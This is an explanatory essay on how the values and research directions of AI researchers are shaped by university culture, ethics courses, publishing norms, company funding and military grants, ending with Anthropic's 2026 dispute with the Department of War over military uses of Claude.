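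It is less clear that students' values changed. In a survey of Harvard's graduating class, about 31% were going into finance or consulting, but only 6% wanted to be in either field ten years later. Many hoped to move into health, research or a business of their own. These students had learned to want a certain first job while keeping other long-term goals. Some will get used to the salary and colleagues and stay, so a job chosen for prestige at 21 may determine which company has a chance to influence them.

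Binder and colleagues found most of their interviewees through career-minded student clubs, so the sample probably exaggerates how much students think about prestige. The interviews were also done in 2013 and 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But the process does not depend on any particular industry. An AI lab that hires a few admired students each year could gain the same status on campus, and people would then apply for the prestige as well as the mission.

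Student groups concerned about AI risk could have a similar influence. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and MIT AI Alignment, for example, run reading groups that introduce newcomers to AI safety. Someone who joins in the first year gains information, friends and an idea of a worthwhile career at the age when Binder's interviewees were most open to suggestion. But members may already have been worried about AI when they joined. To test whether a reading group changes its members, organisers with more applicants than places could admit people by lottery, then compare the beliefs and jobs of those admitted and those turned away a few years later.

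### Ethics courses in computing

Many computer science departments now deliberately try to influence students' values. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which began in 2017, sends philosophers into ordinary computing courses to teach sessions on ethical problems in the material. Cech recommends a similar approach because she thinks a separate ethics class gives students the impression that ethics is not real engineering. The University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* reports that courses with such sessions had more than 8,000 enrolments in a year.

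Enrolments only show how many students the teaching reaches. Harvard's programme has reported favourable student surveys, but students can enjoy a session on biased algorithms without going on to build fairer ones. Evaluations can measure at least three other things: what students know, what they value or intend, and what they do. One can change without the others. Howland and colleagues describe a survey of 450 engineering students at American universities, who answered the same questions two years apart. The students had become better at ethical reasoning and did more voluntary work, but they had also become more likely to cheat, and their knowledge of engineering ethics had not improved much.

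*Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared the attitudes and intentions of 67 students who had taken a technology ethics course with those of 315 similar students who had not. All the students imagined developing products such as facial recognition software and explained how they would decide what to do. On a seven-point scale of how far they saw an ethical issue in the product, those who had taken the course averaged 5.8 and the others 5.2. Students who had taken the course also said they would give more weight to society's goals, give less to their organisation's, and consult more widely. But the two groups did not differ significantly in moral awareness when the description left students to spot the ethical problem themselves, as engineers usually must.

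Students had chosen the course, so they may have cared more about ethics from the start. Foster-Hanson and colleagues planned to measure everyone before and after, but only 33 students from the course completed both surveys, and the researchers do not claim that the course caused the differences. Google funded the study, although a technology company would probably not have welcomed one of the results. Students who had taken the course were more likely to think that developers usually put their own careers first. That belief could prepare them for pressure at work, or persuade them that everybody gives in to it.

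Surveys of working engineers come closer to measuring behaviour. In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech report on a survey of more than 500 engineers. Those who had formal training in ethics and public welfare at university were 30% more likely than those who had none to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have done something about one. A related analysis, *Learning to prioritize the public good*, found that training in engineering classes was linked to such actions, while training at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference. Nearly a third of engineers said they had never had any such training.

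The engineers were describing their own past, and conscientious people may be more likely both to remember an ethics class and to speak up. But if memory were the whole explanation, they should remember training at work just as well, and that training should look equally effective. The effect of students' own choices is harder to rule out, because those who already care about ethics can pick courses that include more of it.

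Some students who may go on to build AI want more of this teaching. The abstract of another study, listed with *Learning to prioritize the public good* in the National Science Foundation's repository, describes interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university. Most were deeply concerned about AI's ethical problems, and most felt unprepared to deal with them at work. They said their courses often left ethics out or treated it as a "soft" skill. This fits Cech's description of what engineering schools value, but the students' concern suggests that many had not adopted those values.

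The University of Michigan may soon provide a better test. Its computer science department decided that its old ethics course for final-year students was out of date and came too late. *WIP: Teaching Empathy, Leadership, and Ethics in Computing* (Padiyath, 2026) reports that a new course became compulsory for about 300 students a term from autumn 2026. Because nobody can opt out, researchers could compare the last students to take the old course with the first to take the new one, without worrying that the keenest students had chosen the new one. To find out whether the new course changed what graduates do, they could ask both groups a few years into their jobs whether they had ever objected to a project or delayed a product over safety.

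## How company money and publishing norms steer AI research

A doctoral student in machine learning spends years trying to get papers accepted, compared with the few hours an ethics course takes up in a computing degree. The student learns from each acceptance or rejection which questions researchers in the field think are worth asking. Companies also influence what students learn, because they pay for some of the research, own most of the large computers and hire most of the graduates.

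### What the field rewards

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a few yearly conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where other researchers review the submissions. Universities and companies judge people partly by how many of their papers these conferences accept, so a student who wants a job has to learn what reviewers like.

Reviewers often like papers that report a better score on a benchmark. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric for comparing models on a particular task. A student who spends a year raising a score has a result that reviewers can assess quickly, while one who spends the year asking whether the task was worth doing may have nothing to submit. After the first student publishes, others try to beat the new score. A few years later, the first student is reviewing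 papers and supervising students, and will probably teach them to choose problems the same way.

In one popular exercise, beginners predict which passengers died on the Titanic. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that the answer depends mostly on a passenger's sex and fare, but that people have used the task in hundreds of tutorials, blog posts and studies without considering the inequality behind the deaths. Schmidt made a similar complaint about physics exams.

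Academics also need grants. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, write that universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellence, so professors may study what funders will pay for instead of what they consider most important. The US National Science Foundation funded 26% of proposals in one year and 19% in the next, which makes an unusual proposal riskier. Allen and Taufer draw partly on their own experience as professors, and they want research on how often professors choose topics this way.

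### The values in 100 influential papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure the field's priorities. The team studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, so the results describe the field before ChatGPT. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded a value whenever a sentence presented some quality of the research as desirable. For example, a sentence saying that a model outperforms its rivals counted towards performance. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they read, ending with 59.

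Pairs of readers independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences. After allowing for chance, they agreed only moderately on which values a whole paper contained. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) reported an earlier coding of the same papers that shows how much such judgements can change the figures.

| Share of the 100 papers | Earlier coding | Final coding |
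|---|---|---|
| Performance | 87% | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data) | 79% | 89% |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% |
| Efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% |
| No mention of a social need | 71% | 68% |
| No mention of possible harm | 98% | 98% |

The shares for technical values rose by 9 to 14 points, but performance ranked first in both codings and almost no papers discussed harm. In the final coding, only 15% of papers explained at all how the work would meet a social need, and none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Birhane notes that one paper in the sample, on swapping faces in images, did not mention deepfakes.

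Even measuring performance involves a moral choice, because researchers usually count the share of correct answers and weight every example equally. Suppose a test for facial recognition contains 95 light-skinned faces and five dark-skinned ones. Software that fails on all five dark-skinned faces can still score 95%. The laboratory in Cech's story, whose software failed for several visiting pupils, could have published a high score on such a test.

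The study is weaker evidence of what researchers care about in private. Authors write to win over reviewers, and Birhane and colleagues say that the papers show what authors believe the community values. A researcher who worries about surveillance may leave it out because the page limit is tight and no reviewer will ask about it. The team also chose highly cited papers, which reflect what the field admired more than what a typical member wrote.

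*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. People labelled about 1,000 sentences for ten values, and the researchers then used lists of telltale words to find the same values in the rest. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, as in the smaller study. But an abstract is the part of a paper least likely to discuss harm, and Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods favour values that are easy to spot.

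The near-silence about harm has partly ended. NeurIPS now makes authors complete a checklist that asks whether they discuss the positive and negative effects of their work on society. The checklist, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), lets authors answer that the question does not apply if they explain why. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for checking scientific research, answered, "We don't see negative societal impact in this work". That may well be right, but such an answer takes only seconds to write, so the checklist has probably changed the content of papers more than their authors' thinking.

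### Grants and shared authors

In 2018 and 2019, 79% of the papers in Birhane's sample had company funding or an author employed by a company, nearly double the share a decade earlier. These two kinds of tie are not equally common.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, and free computing time may not appear as funding. Public bodies and charities funded about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, far more than companies did. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a similar pattern in papers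 on foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for many uses. Most of these papers named no type of funder, but about 85% of those that did had government support and 29% had company support.

Company money looks more common in counts of professors than in counts of papers, because one grant in a long career is enough for a professor to be counted. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77, or 52%, had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Depending on how many of the other 118 had, the share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. When past jobs, internships and student fellowships were also counted, the share among professors with known histories rose to 84%.

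Joint authorship is also more common than acknowledged funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examines 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Nearly 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. The study classes all of these papers as having a conflict of interest, meaning that an author has a loyalty that could affect their judgement, whether or not it did. A paper that a professor writes with a Google engineer therefore counts the same as one by a professor who works part-time for Google.

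The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in that field, does not require authors to declare such interests, though many journals do. Even disclosure rules may not be enough to inform readers. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 articles from leading journals that have such rules. They found that 49% of the articles had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Long-term ties were concentrated in a small group of scientists. Nearly all of the most published authors had ties, as did about a third of the academics who edited the articles, so company-linked researchers also helped decide what others could publish.

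Undisclosed ties matter most when researchers advise governments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article urging a high standard of evidence for AI regulation did not list the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. Casper and colleagues disagree with the article, and its authors may have reached their view independently, but a legislator reading it would want to know about those affiliations.

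### Computers and data

Few universities can afford to train a large model. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, for days at a time. Companies train their largest models on many thousands of GPUs. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government's non-military spending on academic AI research was $1.5 billion, the same amount that Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Those figures are several years old, and companies' spending has grown enormously since.

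Academics still publish more foundation-model papers than companies do. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 from 2022 to 2024 with a senior author at a university, and 1,425 with one at a company. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. But only about 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text or images. Most were about adapting or running existing models, often ones released by companies. Cost is probably part of the reason, since pre-training studies used significantly more GPUs, though academics may also find the other subjects more interesting.

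Papers that use more computing power also tend to be cited more, although Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one with total processing speed. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers language research from 2020 to 2025, cautions that computing power does not guarantee influence. Papers with company authors reported more computing power, even after allowing for topic, year and conference. Much of the field still works on a small scale. Only about 12% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count had used nine or more.

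An academic who needs more computing power can collaborate with a company or send a student there as an intern. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the National Science Foundation, this gives some researchers access to clusters at Google, Meta and Nvidia, but they cannot always publish the work. The company can then influence both what they study and whether the results are published. Public computing programmes also provide access, but researchers at the best-funded universities use most of the capacity.

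### Who leaves

Companies also recruit researchers, both established academics and new graduates. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an analysis of publication records by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, in which a quarter of the AI researchers at five leading research institutions went to companies. Researchers who were highly cited or worked on deep learning, the method behind today's large models, were especially likely to go.

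Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to leave universities. OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, far more than a university pays a professor, and companies now add shares that can be worth much more. But a researcher who wants to train large models may have to leave even if she doesn't care about the money. We therefore can't conclude from the number who move that AI researchers are greedy or that they agree with their new employers.

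If the professors who most want to build large models leave for companies, those who remain will on average be more interested in theory, small models or criticism of the industry, even if nobody has changed their mind. Their students will meet fewer people who know how large models work. Some professors work for both a university and a company. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the Vector Institute in Toronto, whose faculty have included a Google vice president and the heads of AI groups at Uber and Nvidia. Companies provided about a third of its funding.

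### Companies at conferences

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. Abdalla and Abdalla found that at least two large technology companies had also sponsored the conference at the highest level every year from 2015, and more than five had in some later years. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company, and the exception had four heads of AI from large banks.

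Workshop organisers choose the speakers and decide what counts as part of the subject. A privacy workshop run by Google researchers, for instance, focused mostly on protecting data from attackers and less on privacy as a human right. Google has a commercial reason to prefer the narrower problem, but engineers also prefer problems they can solve, wherever they work.

Companies may come to need conferences less. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that funded papers became less common after 2020 partly because companies began releasing important results on their own websites, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 report. Researchers read and cite these reports even though no conference has reviewed them.

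### Has academic research come to resemble company research?

Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, tested this on about 9,250 AI papers with public code. About 80% came from purely academic teams, 15% from mixed teams and 5% from companies alone. To measure how widely each group spread its attention, Houssard used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

p is the share of a group's papers on one topic, and the sum runs over all topics. H is zero if every paper is on the same topic and rises as papers spread more evenly over more topics. Because larger groups tend to cover more topics, Houssard compared random samples of equal size.

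Purely academic papers covered a wider range of topics and combined them in less conventional ways. Mixed teams chose topics much as company teams did and were less likely than academics to formally publish their papers. Houssard concludes that if academic and company research are converging, they are doing so through mixed teams, while the rest of academia has kept its own habits.

A company partner may have changed what these academics work on, or academics who already liked commercially useful topics may have found company partners more easily. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers before and after they gain a company affiliation. If their topics change only afterwards, it is more likely that the company influenced them, although a researcher might also take the affiliation because her interests have begun to change.

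### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a research council that by 1986 claimed to have given independent scientists more than $130 million. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, and they paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The companies later showed jurors a list of the universities they had supported.

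According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the funding was meant to make the companies look responsible, give them influence over universities, affect which questions scientists asked, and identify sympathetic academics who could speak for the industry. They find signs of each aim in the technology industry. Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects, according to leaked documents, and a former member of its policy staff described using a professor to influence policy. Google has itself treated funding as a reason to doubt a critic, when it dismissed a campaign group's criticism because the group took money from its rival Oracle.

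Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding distorts research even if the companies don't intend it to, because academics who need money will adapt their proposals to the funder. They do not claim that the companies set out to corrupt research, and they have no documents like those that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. Their argument is plausible, but the tobacco case is poor evidence for it, since those documents showed that the tobacco companies distorted research on purpose.

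The products differ too. Tobacco companies had one overwhelming fact to hide, whereas AI has many uses and its harms are harder to trace. A company that funds computer vision research may simply want better computer vision. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the comparison is imperfect and say they chose it partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, because colleagues had been too quick to assume that peer review would protect them. The comparison is a good answer to that assumption, since medical journals had peer review as well, but it cannot show how far company money has distorted AI research.

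### What companies contribute

Many academics want closer ties with companies. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) recommends joint grants and jointly funded students, arguing that companies have expertise, offer young researchers a career and know which problems matter in practice. Without that contact, a university group may spend years on a flaw that company engineers fixed long ago, or never hear of one that affects millions of users.

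Companies also give away tools that their critics use, since studying how a language model goes wrong requires access to one. Meta created PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning, and academics used Meta's Llama models more than any others in the papers Hao and colleagues examined. In Houssard's sample, teams that mixed company and academic researchers had more success with both their papers and their code than purely academic teams, although companies may choose partners who were already successful.

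The benefits of company funding may have a limit. Bosten and Kleinberg describe an Italian study in which academics' research output rose with such funding up to a point, after which the advantage disappeared.

### Findings, topics and opportunities

The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine and nutrition. In one review of nutrition research that Bosten and Kleinberg cite, studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies with no industry funding. Nobody has done a similar count for AI, and Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether company authors reach different conclusions. A false claim about a benchmark score is also fairly easy to expose if the model is public, because rivals can rerun the test. Research on whether a chatbot harms its users is more like medical research, because the answer depends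 on whom researchers study, for how long and by what standard.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes two Meta studies that used different statistical standards. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. In a study of the 2020 US election, conducted with academics, the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, and an apparent effect on votes for Donald Trump was no longer statistically significant. The correction was good practice, but a company that chooses its standard separately for each study can make benefits easier to find than harms.

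Company funding can also bias a field's findings without making any scientist dishonest. Suppose ten scientists study whether an app harms teenagers, and five of them use a method that rarely detects slow-acting harm. If the app's maker funds only those five, they will publish more, win promotion and train more students. The published evidence will become more favourable to the app, even though no scientist has changed a result or an opinion. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection.

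About half the articles in the 2026 study of social media research had company ties, but the share varied by subject. It was higher in research on users who share misinformation and lower in research on how platforms affect what spreads. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot show that the money caused this pattern, but the pattern suits companies that would rather blame users than product design. In AI research, Gnewuch and Ruas found small differences by funding source. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none.

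The effect on opportunities is clearer, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A professor who suspects a different pre-training method would make large models safer cannot test the idea at full scale on four GPUs. She can try it on a small model and hope the result carries over, persuade a company to run the experiment, or join one.

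## Governments as funders and customers of AI research

Professors who lack GPUs can also ask governments for help. Governments fund far more academic AI papers than companies do, and in the United States much of that money has come from the military. Grant agencies can influence which questions professors study. Governments also buy AI systems, and a large government customer can threaten a company's revenue if the company won't sell on its terms.

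### From a call for proposals to a habit of mind

An agency publishes a call for proposals describing the problems it wants solved, and scientists fit their proposals to the call, as Schmidt described. The grants pay doctoral students, who write their theses on the agency's topics and learn the field's terms for them. Some of these students become professors, teach the same terms to others and advise the agency on later calls.

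*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes a 2010 call in which DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, sought a "smart camera" for unmanned vehicles. The camera would learn what was ordinary in a scene, report anything unusual and predict what people would do next. In DARPA's illustration, a boy carrying a box walks up to a soldier, and the camera predicts that he will hand the box over. A student could spend five years working on such predictions and think of herself only as a computer vision researcher. She might also get used to treating unusual behaviour as something to report, and take that habit to a company that makes cameras for shops.

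A doctoral student funded by DARPA may have wanted to work on computer vision all along, in which case the agency paid for a thesis she would have written anyway. DARPA has changed her outlook only if she still thinks about problems the way the agency does when no grant depends on it.

### Defence money and early AI

In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards argues that Cold War strategy shaped computers, which in turn made the strategy seem possible. The title refers to the idea that the United States could use automated military systems to watch and control the world from a central point. One of his examples is Operation Igloo White, which ran from 1967 to 1972 and cost about $1 billion a year. The Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. When the sensors detected a truck, a moving white line appeared on a screen in Thailand, and computers guided jets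 to bomb that square of the map. North Vietnam's allies learned to fool the sensors with recordings of truck engines and bags of urine. In one year the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than the American embassy believed North Vietnam had, and officials still called the operation a success.

The military also paid for most early computer research. The Cache Flush's *The Closed World* (2023), a podcast reading from the book's second chapter, estimates that the federal government spent $15–20 million in 1950 and industry less than $5 million. Companies saw no immediate profit in AI, and for more than two decades from the early 1960s, DARPA, then called ARPA, provided as much as 80% of the field's yearly funding.

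Edwards thinks this support was rarely disinterested, because military aims pushed the technology in particular directions. But he also found that civilian scientists proposed military uses for computers more often than officers did. The Computer History Museum's note on one of his talks, *Paul Edwards*, gives the example of SAGE, a computerised air-defence system that began with academic scientists and engineers.

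Edwards's boldest claim is that the Cold War affected AI's theories as well as its budget. Military projects brought together many of the people who came to describe the mind as a machine for processing information. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, he sees "strong, concrete connections" between the closed world and AI's "microworlds", simplified settings in which researchers tested their programs. A program that stacks toy blocks on an imaginary table has complete information about a small world, much as the commanders of Igloo White thought they had about the trail. The likeness is suggestive, but there is a simpler explanation. Early computers could barely see or move, so toy blocks were among the few things AI researchers could work with, regardless of who funded the research.

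### What AI training did to Philip Agre

Philip Agre earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) discusses Agre's proposal for a "critical technical practice", in which AI researchers would examine the metaphors and assumptions behind their work while continuing to build systems. Agre came to this idea after years of being unable to think of anything new.

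As a student he looked for an original thesis topic but kept arriving at solutions that others had already published. When he studied how a machine might learn a concept from examples, every approach led to the same mathematical structure, a lattice of all possible definitions. He later concluded that this was unavoidable only for someone who shared the field's ideas about what concepts and learning are.

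Agre had similar trouble with the word "planning". In AI it had a precise meaning, roughly a program's working out a list of steps in advance and then carrying them out. Researchers also used it loosely for anything orderly that people do. When Agre said that people mostly don't get through the day by following plans, his colleagues thought he was making the absurd claim that nothing organises human behaviour.

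Books from other fields did not help at first, because he read philosophy as if it were a specification for a machine. He broke this habit partly by filling notebooks with small events from his own life, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes, and by struggling with Martin Heidegger and Michel Foucault until he could follow them on their own terms. Colleagues who heard his criticisms told him to write a program that worked better than theirs, which is much like a reviewer asking for a higher benchmark score.

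Military money paid for much of this. A foundation that supported defence research funded Agre's first five years of graduate school, and ARPA paid him later. The foundation made its fellows listen to lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, but it also knowingly supported students who opposed militarism. Agre read much of his philosophy and literary theory at these funders' expense. He thought broad topics such as vision, learning and planning suited both students, who felt free to follow their curiosity, and officials, who could easily explain how the work would help the armed forces.

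Agre's story is better evidence about his field than about its funders. He had absorbed a taste for formal models, which many of the psychologists and mathematicians who founded AI would probably have had without the Cold War. He was also looking back as a critic, and may have remembered his old way of thinking as narrower than it was. Still, he describes training that limited which ideas he could understand. Surveys of students' values would miss this effect, because it could occur without changing anything he cared about.

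Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, eventually created Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to events as they happened. Other researchers cited it widely, partly because the military had begun to want autonomous battlefield robots. In 1983 DARPA had started a $600 million programme that tied AI research to specific products, including a driverless military vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Agre could not tell whether changes in military thinking had influenced him without his noticing, or had made his laboratory more willing to tolerate his unusual research.

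### Did researchers just relabel their own work?

Many scientists believed they did the research they wanted and described it in whatever terms would get military funding. The linguist Noam Chomsky said in 2016 that the military "didn't care" what researchers did, and that the Pentagon was a convenient way to develop new industries with taxpayers' money.

Edward Feigenbaum's memories support this. With ARPA's support, he led early work at Stanford on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning. He told William Aspray, in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), that the technical content of his proposals was "all ours". ARPA officials commented on drafts and helped shape them so that the agency's front office would approve them. If he decided halfway through a year that another problem was more interesting, nobody objected. One official, J.C.R. Licklider, told him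 he was asking for too little and should double his budget.

Feigenbaum, however, was an unusual applicant. He thought Licklider had probably got his name from his former professors, and he acknowledged that outsiders saw ARPA as a club for the students of a few famous men. He also received more money over the years from the National Institutes of Health than from ARPA, so he could have survived a quarrel with the military. ARPA became more demanding in the early 1970s, when its director asked what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum and others had to write a long defence of the field.

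*Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) reports a study of all 111 defence contracts that Stanford faculty held on one day in February 1971, across every field of science. The Stanford researchers saw themselves as searching objectively for scientific truth, but the Defense Department recorded a military purpose for the same projects. It described one semiconductor study as concerning materials used in night-vision devices, though the scientist in charge objected that his work had no connection with such devices.

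He may have been right about his intentions, and the Army may have been right about how it could use his results. The Navy supported a particle accelerator at Stanford, even though most of the physics had no apparent military use, because it wanted the refrigeration technology, which could improve radar and electronic warfare systems on ships. The scientists did not need to relabel their work to get this support.

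The Department received between four and ten times as many proposals as it could fund. Independent scientists judged each proposal's quality, military laboratories judged its usefulness, and it had to satisfy both. As with the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, every scientist who won a contract could truthfully say that the idea was their own. But their students would learn the subjects the military had picked, and some of the scientists it turned down might choose a different subject next time. Glantz and Albers concluded that available funding biased what scientists chose to work on, even though they carried out each project objectively.

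Relabelling research for a funder therefore protects a scientist's intentions better than it protects the direction of a field. Even her intentions may change over time, because someone who explains every year why her work matters to the Army may start to believe it.

### Military grants since 2007

Widder and two colleagues collected 7,187 documents from Defense Department funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to find relevant passages and then read a selection closely, so their results give examples of what the Department wanted but don't show how often it wanted them. One of the colleagues, Lucy Suchman, is among the critics of AI whom Agre sought out as a student.

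Researchers often defend military grants by distinguishing basic research, done without a particular application in mind, from applied research. Widder and colleagues argue that this distinction gives them "moral wiggle room". A 2024 fellowship programme offered money for ambitious "blue sky" research, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs and also aimed to train students for the defence workforce. Another call for basic research, on laser sensing, mentioned that the results could help to aim artillery.

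Universities make similar distinctions. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, separates weapons research from other research. It classified Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not put weapons on it.

The influence goes both ways, which Widder and colleagues call "mutual enlistment". Techniques that became fashionable among academics soon appeared in the calls. In 2017 and 2018 the Department complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility" and excluded it from several calls. By 2021 officials were treating AI as inevitable, though they still listed many of the same faults. In 2016 the neuroscience calls included work on helping soldiers recover from brain injuries, while later ones were for AI inspired by the brain and ways to link soldiers with AI systems. A neuroscientist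 who wanted to help injured soldiers would then have found it harder to get money from this programme.

Funders can also change a field's working habits. Widder and colleagues cite earlier research on language processing, a field where the Department moved from funding projects patiently to judging them by benchmarks. This helped create the preference for measurable improvement that students now learn from conference reviewers.

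Widder and colleagues studied calls for grant proposals and did not test whether the grants changed anybody's views. One of the colleagues, Sireesh Gururaja, has had some military funding for his own research, though not for this study, and still published a severe criticism of such funding. His case counts against a strong version of their argument because he, like Agre, took the money without adopting the funder's outlook. Critics who write papers are easier to find than researchers whose doubts faded quietly, so two such cases are little evidence of how common either outcome is.

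### What researchers say about military work

AI researchers working in the United States trusted the US military less than the American public did, which suggests that defence money had not made them think like the military. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The researchers rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those who worked in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a survey the year before.

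The researchers objected to some kinds of military and intelligence work more than others. Each was asked about two of three kinds of project that other researchers in their country might work on.

| Type of work | Average view (−2 = strongly oppose, 2 = strongly support) | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
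| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

About 31% of respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. A quarter said they would speak out publicly. Most also supported Google's 2018 decision, after a staff protest, not to renew its contract for the military's Project Maven.

Researchers can say in a survey that they would resign without having to do it, so the share who actually would is surely lower. Only 17% of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and those who did were more likely than the others to work in universities. Zhang and colleagues did not compare researchers who had military grants with those who did not, which would be a better test of whether the money changes people. They had some funding from the Minerva Research Initiative, a Defense Department programme for social science, but still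 reported that their respondents had little trust in the military.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals in the United States at about the same time. According to Zhang and colleagues, these professionals were also more opposed to battlefield uses than to other military work. The title of CSET's report quotes two opposing views of military projects, "cool projects" and "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine". Both surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before chatbots became useful to armies, and either development could have changed many minds.

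### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about military use of AI. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the Department. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Department used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

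Anthropic refused two uses. The first was mass surveillance inside the United States, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. He said the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable for them. He said the Department had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability.

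According to Amodei, the Department would buy only from companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models and removed these two restrictions. He said it threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which no American company had ever been called. It also threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradict each other, because the label implies that Anthropic is a danger, while using the Act implies that Claude is essential.

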